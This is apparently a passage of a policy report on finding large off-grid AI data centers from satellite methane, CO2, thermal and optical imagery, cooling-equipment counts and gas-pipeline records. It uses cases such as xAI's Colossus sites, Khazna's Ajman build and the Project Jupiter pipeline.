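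An analyst can roughly estimate a plant's size from its CO2 emission rate. If a reading of 53 tonnes an hour could be off by 50 percent in either direction, a simple-cycle plant might be generating anywhere from 50 to 150 MW. A more efficient plant would generate more power for the same CO2.

Because CO2 is difficult to measure, Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions around the world, looks instead for water vapor from cooling towers and from scrubbers that remove sulfur. But only 4 percent of power plants have suitable equipment, according to *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025), and simple-cycle turbines and piston engines normally don't. For the rest, Climate TRACE multiplies each plant's known capacity by an average for its country and fuel, which doesn't work for a plant missing from its database.

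### Methane from piston engines

Piston engines leave some of their fuel unburned, and the methane that escapes with the exhaust is called methane slip. *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026) estimates the slip at about 2.8 percent of the methane entering the engine, based on the EPA's factor for engines that burn gas with extra air. That factor comes from reporting rules for the oil and gas industry, so a new engine at a data center could have noticeably more or less slip.

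Large piston engines are more efficient than simple-cycle turbines, with a typical heat rate of around 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 100 MW of engines would take in about 15 tonnes of methane an hour. If 2 to 3 percent of it slipped through unburned, they would release 300 to 450 kg an hour, and the EPA's figure gives about 420 kg. Turbines burn their fuel much more completely. The EPA's general factor for them, 0.0086 pounds of methane per million Btu, gives about 4 kg an hour for the reference site, which is far too little for any of these satellites to detect.

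Methane emissions of 420 kg an hour would be well above Tanager-1's predicted detection limit and slightly above the range where its Permian detections become scarce. They would also exceed GHGSat's limit, which Duren and colleagues give as 120 kg an hour for a 50% chance of detection, or about 180 in independent studies. Either system should have a good chance of detecting the methane from 100 MW of piston engines in a clear image. PRISMA, EnMAP and EMIT would be much less reliable at that rate.

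Detection is somewhat harder than in the Casa Grande tests because the methane comes from many stacks. With 4.5 MW engines, there would be 23 stacks, each emitting about 18 kg of methane an hour, too little for a satellite to detect individually. The engines stand close together in rows, so the plumes would merge downwind. If a wind of 3 meters a second blew across a row 200 meters long, the methane column would rise by a little under 2 percent. A single GHGSat pixel has a measurement error of about 2.1 percent, so an analyst would have to recognize the plume from many slightly raised pixels. If the wind blew along the row and the plume were only 60 meters wide, the rise would be about 6 percent, which is much easier to see.

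Larger engine plants would be conspicuous. OpenAI's Shackelford County campus will use more than five hundred 4.25 MW engines to supply computers that draw 1.4 GW, according to SemiAnalysis. Generating 1.4 GW with 2.8 percent slip would release almost 6 tonnes of methane an hour. Even TROPOMI, which has far larger pixels, can sometimes detect individual methane sources above about 8 tonnes an hour.

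How often methane would help depends on which machines owners choose. Cleanview data reported by Hausfather suggest that piston engines will power about 34 percent of planned off-grid data center capacity and simple-cycle turbines about 46 percent. Those shares are uncertain because developers have identified the equipment for only about 30 percent of the capacity.

### Telling engines from leaks

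Many off-grid data centers are being built in gas-producing regions, where methane plumes are common. By February 2026, Carbon Mapper had published more than 700 plumes detected by Tanager-1 in the Permian Basin alone, which includes GW Ranch's county. A plume of 420 kg an hour would look ordinary there. It would be much more suspicious in a region with no gas industry, landfills or large livestock farms.

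Gas also leaks before it reaches a generator, and Hausfather uses a US average loss of 2.3 percent of production. For the reference site, that is about 400 kg an hour, nearly as much as 100 MW of piston engines would release. But this gas escapes from wells, pipelines and processing plants that may be hundreds of kilometers away, so it doesn't help reveal the site.

Repeated images can help an analyst tell engines from leaks. Large leaks are often intermittent, according to Duren and colleagues, whereas engines that power a data center release methane day and night. Engines also release CO2 in the same place, about 45 tonnes an hour for 100 MW, while a leaking valve releases almost none. An analyst can look for both gases in one Tanager-1 image. Flares and gas compressor stations can also release both gases, and many compressor stations use the same type of engine. An analyst who found the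 two plumes together would therefore still need a sharp photograph or a thermal image to see what was there.

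## Colossus, Ajman and a Texas bitcoin mine: heat and structures in satellite images

An analyst who finds a plume of exhaust can use satellite photographs to see what kind of machines produced it, and thermal images to see which of them are hot. Optical satellites take the photographs by recording reflected sunlight. Thermal satellites record the infrared radiation that surfaces give off because of their temperature, so they also work at night. Clouds and roofs block the view of both.

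### What a photograph shows

Images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free, and their 10-meter pixels are sharp enough to show cleared land, new roads and large roofs. Recognizing individual machines requires pixels of about 50 centimeters or less, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy research group. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, covering a country the size of Spain once would cost over $7 million.

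From above, a gas turbine's exhaust stack looks like a circle and its air filter like a gray square, and the turbines usually stand in rows facing the same way. Backup generators are smaller pale boxes lined up beside the computer halls. Cooling towers have a few large fans on top, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones, which an analyst can count only in images with pixels of about 30 centimeters. Fuel tanks and solar arrays are easy to recognize. The computer halls are harder because a warehouse can have the same big flat roof, though trucks and loading bays around the edges suggest a warehouse.

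The research institute Epoch AI catalogs large AI data centers and looks for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that even sites with their own power plants almost always join the grid eventually. A hidden off-grid site would have a power plant with its own transformers, like the 17 that xAI installed at Southaven, and would not need a substation for a grid connection.

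The power plant may be outside the image. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on August 22, 2025, but its image showed neither a substation nor the turbines, which were about a mile away in Mississippi. An analyst who examined only the land around the computer halls would have found a large computing site but no source of power.

### How pixel size dilutes a hot stack

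Photographs are less useful once construction ends, because little changes outside a finished data center. Parked cars show that staff are there, but not that the computers are running. Thermal images can show which equipment is in use, but only if each pixel covers a small enough area.

Suppose a 16 MW turbine has a stack 2 meters wide with an inside temperature of 500°C, and the ground around it is at 20°C. At an infrared wavelength of 10 micrometers, each square meter of the hot surface gives off about 25 times as much radiation as the ground. The stack opening covers 3.1 square meters, about a quarter of the 12 square meters covered by a pixel 3.5 meters across. If the opening fell entirely within one pixel, that pixel would receive about seven times as much radiation as its neighbors and appear to be at about 205°C. If the opening fell evenly across four pixels, each would appear to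 be at nearly 90°C.

Each pixel in Landsat 8's free thermal images is 100 meters across and covers 10,000 square meters. The same opening fills 0.03 percent of that area and raises the pixel's apparent temperature by only 0.4°C. Even if one pixel contained all seven of the reference site's turbines, it would appear only about 3°C warmer, and a dark roof could easily have the same effect.

Piston engines are fainter. An engine stack 0.6 meters wide at 400°C would make a 3.5-meter pixel appear about 20°C warmer. Generating 100 MW would take 23 of these stacks, and together they would make a 100-meter pixel appear less than 1°C warmer.

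These figures assume the camera looks straight down into the stack. From an angle, it would see less of the hot interior. At night, shorter wavelengths make the stack much easier to detect. At 4 micrometers, it gives off about 2,000 times as much radiation as the ground, so it would stand out even in much larger pixels.

The cooling equipment is much less hot but covers more ground. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of 119 chillers for roughly 200 MW, the reference site would need about 60. If each covered 30 square meters and was 10°C warmer than its surroundings, together they would raise the temperature reading of a 100-meter pixel by about 2°C. Both halves of the site would therefore be hard to detect in coarse thermal images, but 3.5-meter images should show them.

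### The bitcoin mine in Rockdale

The closest thing to a test on a large computing site is a thermal image from SatVu (2025), a British company that sells such images. The image, released in December 2025 at 3.5-meter resolution, shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest data centers in the United States. Chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out by their heat. The company says the image clearly shows which parts of the mine were active and which were dormant.

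That is plausible, given how strongly hot equipment should stand out at this resolution. But SatVu did not publish the image's date, any temperatures, or the power the mine was using at the time, so outsiders cannot check whether the areas it called dormant were off or whether hotter equipment was drawing more power. The release describes the mine's activity as "near-real-time," which is hard to assess without a date.

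SatVu makes bolder claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a post aimed at investors. It says heat often reveals, days or weeks before any announcement, that a data center has started up, but the post gives no dated example. SatVu also promises round-the-clock oversight "regardless of weather," although clouds block thermal infrared.

The thermal image also could not identify what the site was used for. SatVu's readers know that it is a bitcoin mine and not an AI data center only because SatVu told them. The image did not test whether a satellite can distinguish working generators from idle ones. The best evidence on that comes from aircraft and drones, including thermal images of Colossus 1 that showed 33 of its 35 turbines giving off heat, according to Gas Outlook.

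Each SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometers, so imaging all of Texas once would take more than 40,000 scenes. The company launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a future constellation could photograph a site up to 20 times a day. That would be useful for watching a suspected site, but for now analysts need another way to choose where to point the camera.

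### Dating construction at Ajman

Photographs are better at tracking construction. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on a data center that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each, so the site's computing capacity would match the reference site's 100 MW. The study compared eight free images, six from Google Earth and two from Sentinel-2, with Khazna's announcements.

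| Image | What it shows | Khazna's statements |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units | none yet |
| October 14, 2024 (Sentinel-2) | The site's outline and a dark line across the ground | October 15: work has begun, and the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 |
| November 16, 2024 | The dark line is a road under construction | |
| April 3, 2025 | Foundations still unfinished | April 21: the "steel structures" are complete, and the initial phase is due in December 2026 |
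| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, going over a dark base layer | |
| August 22, 2025 | Steel frame nearing completion, with bare foundation at the eastern end | |
| November 13, 2025 (Sentinel-2) | Roof well advanced | |

The images supported Khazna's claim that work had begun but contradicted its claim about the steel. The April image was taken 18 days before the announcement, but builders were still laying the base in late May and June, so the gap doesn't explain the discrepancy. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." The original opening date was clearly unrealistic, since the building had no finished roof at the end of the third quarter of 2025.

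Anyone checking a declared site could use this method at almost no cost, but it is much less useful for finding a site. In May 2024, before Khazna announced the project, it looked like any other building work in the image, and a utility's power station stood next to it. According to the study, photographs are poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch because the buildings may be too generic.

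Images taken during construction can also show features that the finished building hides. According to the study, the layout of the foundations may show where the rows of computers will go, which would help in estimating the site's capacity. An analyst who suspects a completed building can look for archived images from before it had a roof.

### Counting equipment at Colossus 1

The study's other case was xAI's Colossus 1. An image from October 19, 2025 shows 12 turbines, three substations, and both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The local utility had published the locations and capacities of two of the substations. The study estimated that the third was about the same size as one with a capacity of 150 MW, which is consistent with the utility's announcement that xAI would receive another 150 MW.

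xAI had a permit for 15 turbines, so the study concluded that the company was obeying it. The count does show that xAI had removed most of the 35 turbines photographed that spring. But it says nothing about how much the remaining turbines were running or emitting, which the permit also limits.

Cleanview still counted 12 turbines in an image from May 13, 2026. They could produce 156 or 198 MW, depending on which of the two ratings xAI's consultant gave for this model at Southaven is right.

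### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses becomes heat, so a data center's cooling equipment gives a rough measure of its power use, whether the power comes from a utility or from turbines. Researchers at Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its footprint, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then count the units in a satellite image and calculate:

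IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of the whole site's power to the computers' power. By default, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 at peak load for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

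The model's estimate closely matched permit data for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and the model estimated the towers' capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which equals 212 MW at the industry's standard conversion of 4.396 kW for every 3 gallons a minute.

Still, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, because the same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. When it compared the model with other estimates, the model gave 77 to 118 percent of their values, and Epoch AI expects the model to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity about 80 percent of the time. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy,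 because the researchers also used them to adjust the model.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI treated the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW for one building, too much for its size. The equipment was actually air-cooled condensers. Some buildings also have no obvious fans outside. One example is Amazon's standard design, which can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

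The cooling at Colossus 2 helps to check Musk's January 2026 claim of a gigawatt cluster, which the turbine count could not settle. Satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling at the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Even twice that much cooling would not have been enough for a gigawatt of computers, so the announcement was almost certainly premature. By August 2026, Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 946 MW.

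Comparing the power use estimated from a site's cooling with the utility's records could also expose self-generation. Epoch AI estimates, partly from company disclosures and regulatory filings, that the computers at Colossus 1 use up to 340 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site would need 476 MW. Cleanview puts its grid supply at 300 MW, so about 176 MW must come from elsewhere, which is roughly what the 12 turbines can supply. If the site's power use were estimated from its cooling alone, an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the gap anywhere from 40 to 366 MW. That range would justify looking for generators but is too wide to show how many there are. At an entirely off-grid site, the utility would have no record of supplying power, so even a poor estimate from the cooling would show that the site had another source.

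### Searching without an address

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center in its sample larger than 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

They attribute the result to how cooling equipment changes with a data center's power. A 10 MW data center fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs a large array of cooling towers or chillers. That combination is unusual, because only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. At 1 MW, the chillers look like those on a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, a data center fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioners.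 The reference site is far above this range, and its power plant would make it even more distinctive.

A perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence. A program that found all 10 of 10 large sites could still have a true miss rate as high as 26 percent. With 30 out of 30, the rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. The four misses do not establish the size of the smallest detectable site. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10 MW threshold rests on this one analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. None of these estimates accounts for owners trying to hide their sites.

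*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026), a newer test with many more images, measured how well seven AI models could identify the infrastructure in 18,756 satellite images from seven continents. Each image covered 600 by 600 meters with 10-meter pixels. The paper scored the models by F1, which combines the share of real sites that a model finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. The best model scored 77.6 percent on data centers but only 27.5 to 46.2 percent on many kinds of power equipment.

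Free images therefore seem better at revealing computer halls than the equipment that powers them. A trailer-mounted turbine almost 100 feet long spans about three Sentinel-2 pixels, and its stack is much smaller than one pixel. Such equipment is obvious at a resolution of 50 centimeters, but a program could recognize little of it at 10 meters.

The test was also easier than a search. Guthrie and colleagues centered every image on a facility that volunteers had already mapped, so the models had to distinguish types of infrastructure, not find data centers among a country's ordinary buildings. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, five of which are hidden data centers. A program that recognizes 80 percent of data centers and wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings would find four of the five, along with about 1,000 false leads. An analyst could then check the flagged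 buildings in sharper images for cooling equipment and generators, so the search would be slow but possible.

Searches by hand have succeeded when the area was small. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite images of the county, found newly cleared land with new buildings, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

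Most of their leads still come from announcements, news and databases. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its catalog covered 15 percent of the world's AI computing, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, its estimate was 46 percent, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The gap mostly reflects unfinished work, since Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites. But because of that gap, a hidden data center would not stand out just because it was missing from the best public list.

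### Visible vapor plumes

*Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, a paper by Climate TRACE researchers, describes programs that use water vapor to detect whether power stations are running. The researchers trained them on images from Sentinel-2, Landsat 8 and Planet's small satellites, which photograph most places daily with 3-meter pixels. They matched each image to the plant's reported output at that moment. One program judged whether a plant was on or off, and another estimated what share of its capacity it was using. A third combined these readings into an average for the previous 30 days.

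The researchers trained the programs mainly on coal plants of at least 500 MW with large curved cooling towers or wet scrubbers, which saturate the exhaust with water. They consider smoke from the stack a weak indicator, because exhaust from efficient or well-controlled plants is hard to see.

The method would not work on the reference site's turbines, which have neither cooling towers nor scrubbers. Their exhaust contains about 43 tonnes of water vapor an hour, but it leaves the stack so hot that it normally mixes with enough air to stay invisible as it cools. A cloud would form only in air colder than about −20°C, according to the calculation meteorologists use for aircraft contrails. The method would usually not work on piston engines either, because their exhaust is also hot and they usually shed the rest of their heat through dry radiators.

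A vapor plume at such a site would more likely come from cooling the computers. If the reference site removed its 100 MW of computer heat entirely by evaporation, it would release about 150 tonnes of water vapor an hour, over three times as much as its turbines. In cool, damp weather, the vapor could form a visible cloud. But Climate TRACE did not train its programs on data center cooling towers, and a site with air-cooled chillers would release no vapor from cooling.

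### Roofs, burial and shared industrial sites

A roof over the generators hides their number and type. Engines are often housed indoors, so a covered plant isn't suspicious in itself. But simple-cycle turbines generating 100 MW take in roughly a thousand tonnes of air an hour, so the building needs large air intakes and hot exhaust stacks. A thermal image with 3.5-meter resolution should show the stacks when the plant is running.

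Burying the computer halls would hide their shape, but the site would still have to release 293 MW of heat through stacks and cooling equipment. Large excavations also leave spoil heaps, roads and disturbed ground, which free satellite images can record over many months. Analysts might not recognize the site as a data center, but they would have good reason to ask what the owner was building.

A shared industrial site is probably the hardest case, because factories also have stacks, cooling towers and substations. The Federation of American Scientists warns that power equipment beside a data hall may have nothing to do with it, but an analyst could just as easily assume that a data center's equipment belongs to the factory. Smaller data centers can also fit inside existing buildings. An analyst would have to look for changes, such as new rows of chillers or more hot stacks than the factory's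 output can explain. A data center would also increase the site's gas use, which could show up in pipeline records.

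## Project Jupiter's pipeline: gas connections and flow data

The 100 MW reference site burns 23 million cubic feet of gas a day, and a site that size normally gets its gas by pipeline. Project Jupiter, a 2.5 GW campus that Oracle and OpenAI plan in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, shows how much an observer can learn from the pipeline alone. The buildings were standing by November 2026 but had no power, because the developers still had neither an air permit for the power plant nor a pipeline to fuel it.

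### How gas reaches a large user

Gas travels long distances in transmission lines, which are high-pressure steel pipes often two to four feet wide. To serve a new customer, a pipeline company cuts into the line and attaches a branch, called a tap. A station at the tap meters the gas and lowers its pressure. A smaller pipe, called a lateral, then carries the gas to the customer's delivery point, where a second station meters it.

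Project Jupiter's lateral, which Transwestern calls the Green Chile Project, would run 17.8 miles, with a 24-inch pipe and a metering station at each end, according to the *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas pipelines. Transwestern is a pipeline company owned by Energy Transfer of Dallas. The notice puts the whole lateral in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, although news reports often describe the gas as coming from El Paso. The lateral would start at a transmission line owned by the El Paso Natural Gas Company.

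The lateral could deliver 400,000 dekatherms a day. A dekatherm is a million Btu, so the reference site uses 24,000 a day. The pipe's capacity limits the power plant's output. It could supply only about 1,670 MW of simple-cycle turbines. To produce 2,500 MW, the plant would have to be 51 percent efficient, which is plausible for the fuel cells that Oracle now plans. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the pipeline, put the planned capacity at nearly 3,000 MW. The plant would have to be about 60 percent efficient to run all of that at once, so the figure probably included spare machines.

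The table compares the reference site with other gas users. The town is Española, New Mexico, which has a little over 10,000 people. Its figure comes from an estimate in KANW's *Texas energy company seeks federal approval for pipeline through New Mexico* (2026) that one day's gas for Project Jupiter would last the town a year. The figures for the ammonia plant and the utility plant are rough calculations from typical efficiencies.

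| User | Million cubic feet a day | Multiple of the reference site |
|---|---|---|
| Española, yearly average | 1 | 0.05 |
| Reference site, 100 MW | 23 | 1 |
| Ammonia plant making 2,000 tonnes a day | 64 | 3 |
| Utility combined-cycle plant, 500 MW at full output | 75 | 3 |
| Green Chile lateral, full | 390 | 17 |
| GW Ranch at its permitted emissions | 1,500 | 65 |

A billion cubic feet supplies about five million US homes for a day, according to MarineLink's *US Court Reverses NJ permit for Williams NESE Natural Gas Pipeline*. The reference site therefore uses as much gas as 115,000 homes. It would be an enormous new customer for a small town's gas company, but an ordinary one for a transmission line that already serves power stations. At Green Chile's pressures and length, the site would need a pipe only about 8 inches wide, because the flow through a long gas pipe rises with roughly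 the 2.5th power of its diameter.

### Who had to approve the line

Transwestern first tried a quick procedure. On January 29, 2026, it sent FERC a "prior notice" request, which would have taken effect automatically if nobody had protested by April 13, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026). The company wanted to start building on April 15 and deliver gas by mid-August.

Public Citizen protested, and so did FERC's staff, because Transwestern had not supplied a required finding from the state's historic preservation office. Transwestern and Oracle asked for more time to supply it, telling FERC that "time is of the essence," but Transwestern missed the deadline. The request then became a full application, which required an environmental assessment.

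The federal Bureau of Land Management controls about 16 miles of the route. In May it granted a right of way after an emergency review that took 14 days instead of the usual year, according to KANW's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026).

Another 0.63 miles, less than 4 percent of the route, crosses land that New Mexico holds in trust. The State Land Office refused access on March 20 and told Energy Transfer to find another route (KANW, *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline*, 2026). The company asked the office to reconsider, but the land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused again on July 14. She wrote that the pipeline would benefit the project's investors without significantly benefiting state land, and that the burden on water and other natural resources would be "extreme" (Bowling, *New Mexico land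 commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*, 2026). The company had 30 days to appeal and did not say whether it would.

Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reported that the refusal could contribute to a delay of years. But FERC's approval may let Transwestern override the refusal, because approval allows a pipeline company to take private land against the owner's wishes. In Mississippi, another company had begun 141 cases to take land this way by early October, according to *Groups challenge ‘unnecessary’ data-center-fueled gas pipeline* (2026). In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that this power extends to state-owned land.

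In August, Transwestern delayed first gas from that month to February 2027, according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). FERC's staff concluded that the pipeline would have no significant environmental effects, and 12 states, led by West Virginia, urged approval, as WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project* reports. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objected on October 5 that the staff had ignored the data center's own emissions. The coalition replied that FERC has no authority over the data center or its generators.

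Work on the power plant had not started by mid-October (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). On November 3, the state and the developers asked to cancel a December hearing on the plant's air permit, which will probably push the decision into 2027 (KRWG, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*). FERC approved five large gas projects that month, but BIC Magazine's *FERC approves Sabine Pass LNG expansion, four other natural gas projects* does not name Green Chile among them.

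### What the pipe made public

Project Jupiter was never secret. The governor signed an agreement with its developer in February 2025, the county approved $165 billion in bonds for it that September, and the developers had also applied for air permits. But several state officials had not heard of the pipeline until a reporter called them in early 2026, weeks after Transwestern had filed a nearly 900-page application.

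The Federal Register notice gave the pipe's length and diameter, its $60.2 million cost, the maximum daily delivery and the customer's name. It also said the gas would generate electricity for an "AI/data center." Later filings disclosed the new start date and a second planned pipe, the Red Chile Lateral, 50 feet from the first. The lateral would branch off a proposed pipeline of more than 500 miles from West Texas to Phoenix and could give the campus more gas or a backup supply.

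FERC's files contain all of this information despite the project's confidentiality agreements. Numerous officials signed them, according to a report by the New Mexico Environmental Law Center, which is suing the county over the project. The developers' lawyer disputes the report's accuracy (KRWG, *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats*, 2026).

The notice lists the customer as Green Chile Ventures, LLC, so someone searching for "Oracle" or "OpenAI" would have missed it. The stated purpose still made the pipeline easy to attribute. Torrez argued that it "has no reason to exist other than to provide fuel for Project Jupiter," and most laterals built for a single customer are similarly easy to trace to a site. An owner could lie about the purpose of a pipeline, as in an air permit application, but lying about the amount of gas or the location would be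 harder, because the pipeline company has to build a pipe big enough for the real flow and run it to the real site.

A smaller connection might get no such notice. In 1994, Transwestern had to ask FERC for permission to add a single tap and its meters, and the Federal Register's *Transwestern Pipeline Co.; Request Under Blanket Authorization* (1994) announced the request. FERC has since relaxed its rules, so a pipeline company can now add many delivery points without asking first, then list them in a yearly report. If the reference site were close to a transmission line, its 8-inch connection could well qualify. The first public sign might then be a new entry in the pipeline company's daily flow data.

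### What interstate pipelines must post

A federal rule, 18 CFR 284.13, requires interstate pipeline companies to publish data about their capacity so that every customer has the same chance to buy it. For each point where gas enters or leaves the system, the company's website must show how much gas the point can handle, how much is scheduled and how much capacity is still available. Anyone can download the figures.

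The company has to update these figures every time it schedules capacity. The industry's standard timetable has five scheduling rounds for each "gas day," which begins at 9 a.m. Central time. Two rounds take place the day before and three during the gas day. A searcher who downloads every round gets five numbers per gas day for each delivery point.

The rule also requires the company to post its transportation contracts, including the customer, the quantity, the dates and the points where the gas enters and leaves. Every quarter the company publishes an index of customers who have reserved capacity. The customer in these records is whoever pays to move the gas, which may be a trading firm rather than the company that burns it.

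The daily figures are the amounts of gas that customers have asked for and the pipeline company has agreed to carry, not meter readings. A plant can burn more or less than its scheduled amount on any one day, but pipeline companies can penalize customers whose use differs too much from the schedule, so scheduled and actual use should stay close over several weeks. Some customers buy "no-notice" service, which lets them take gas without scheduling it first. The company has to post those volumes three days later.

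If Green Chile is built as planned, the same gas should appear in two companies' postings. El Paso Natural Gas would report gas leaving its system at one end of the lateral, and Transwestern would report a delivery to the data center at the other.

### Reading a plant's output from the postings

An analyst starts by matching each delivery point to a known customer, using its name and location, the contracts and satellite images. A point that matches no known power station, factory or town deserves a closer look. Its scheduled quantity then gives an estimate of the plant's output:

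Power in MW = dekatherms a day × 1,000 ÷ (24 × heat rate in Btu per kWh)

Suppose a new point shows 24,000 dekatherms a day. Simple-cycle turbines with a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour would generate 100 MW from that gas, piston engines at 8,500 about 118 MW, and a 60 percent efficient combined-cycle plant about 176 MW. A photograph showing which machines are installed would remove most of this uncertainty.

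The figures also show how demand changes, which helps identify what the customer does. The quantities below are invented but realistic. The second customer is a utility's 500 MW combined-cycle plant, and the third is a gas distributor that serves about 115,000 homes.

| Scheduled dekatherms a day | Cold January weekday | Mild April Sunday | Hot August weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference site | 23,500 | 23,800 | 24,700 |
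| Utility plant | 58,000 | 21,000 | 66,000 |
| Distributor | 62,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 |

The distributor sells most of its gas for heating, while the utility plant's gas use follows electricity demand. The reference site's consumption hardly changes over the year, apart from a small rise in summer because turbines are less efficient in hot air. It would be just as steady within a day, at about 1,000 dekatherms an hour at both 3 a.m. and 6 p.m. The utility plant's consumption might rise from 2,000 to over 3,000 dekatherms an hour between those times in August.

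However, the public figures cover whole days, so an outsider could see whether the site used as much gas on Sunday as on Monday, but not whether it used as much at night as in the afternoon. The pipeline company keeps the hourly readings, and an inspector would need its cooperation to get them. Changes in gas orders across the five scheduling rounds are a weak substitute. A utility plant's operator often has to change its gas order during the day as electricity demand changes, but an off-grid data center would seldom need to.

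Steady gas use suggests a data center but doesn't prove one, because many factories and bitcoin mines use gas just as steadily. While a data center is growing, its gas use may rise in steps over months, because owners usually fill one hall at a time. A site that also draws power from the grid may run its generators irregularly, so its gas use may not be steady at all.

No flow data exist for Project Jupiter because its pipeline has not been built. Qiang and colleagues used gas-delivery records to check xAI's running hours at Southaven, but they already knew about the site. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an analyst could identify an unknown data center from pipeline postings alone.

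### Lines that never leave the state

The posting rule covers interstate pipelines, but the Natural Gas Act leaves the regulation of lines within a single state to that state. This matters most in Texas, which produces more gas than any other state, has a huge network of such lines and is where many of the off-grid data centers are planned. If one of these lines carries Texas gas to a data center in the state, no federal rule requires anyone to publish the daily flow.

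FERC tried to close this gap in 2008. Its Order No. 720 required large pipelines outside its usual authority to post scheduled volumes daily for every point that could handle at least 15,000 dekatherms a day. A simple-cycle plant of about 63 MW uses that much, so the order would have covered the reference site. FERC relied on a 2005 law that let it collect market information from "any market participant."

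Texas pipeline companies sued, and in *Texas Pipeline Association v. FERC* (2011), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down the order. The judges held that the Natural Gas Act puts intrastate pipelines beyond FERC's authority and that the 2005 law had not changed this.

Texas still has some useful records. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, requires pipeline operators to get permits and publishes a map of their lines. A searcher can use the map to see whether a line runs to a suspicious building, and the pipe's diameter to estimate the most gas it could carry, but neither shows whether gas is flowing.

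### Shared delivery points and wellhead gas

A data center can also buy gas from the local distributor. The interstate pipeline company then posts only its total deliveries to the distributor, which combine the site's gas with that of other customers.

How well this hides the site depends on the size of the city and the season. The reference site would double the average demand of a distributor that serves 115,000 homes. If the distributor served a million homes, the site would raise demand by about 12 percent, which a cold winter could easily do too. In summer, when those homes might use a quarter of their yearly average, the site would raise demand by nearly half. An analyst should therefore compare summers, when a new industrial customer is easiest to see. The distributor certainly knows about such a customer, and the state's utility regulator might too.

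Taking gas straight from a wellfield avoids the transmission system. Crusoe, which developed OpenAI's campus in Abilene, began by powering small bitcoin mines with gas that oil companies would otherwise have burned off in flares. A 100 MW site is much harder to supply this way. A good new shale well may produce 10 million cubic feet a day, but its output often falls by more than half within a year. The owner would need several wells at the start and have to keep drilling. Raw gas may also need treatment to remove water, heavier hydrocarbons and poisonous hydrogen sulfide.

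All that equipment is visible from above, although it would attract little attention in a gas field. But Texas operators report each month how much gas a lease produces and where it goes, so a lease that produced 23 million cubic feet a day and sent none of it to a pipeline or processing plant would look odd. If the site used gas that was previously flared, the flares would shrink or go out, and satellites that map flares at night could record the change.

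### Countries that keep flow data secret

Few countries publish as much gas flow data as the United States. European Union rules require operators to publish flows at the main points of their transmission networks but exempt points that serve a single final customer. That exemption would cover a data center with its own lateral. Russia and China publish nothing comparable for individual delivery points. A government hiding a site would control both the flow data and the permits.

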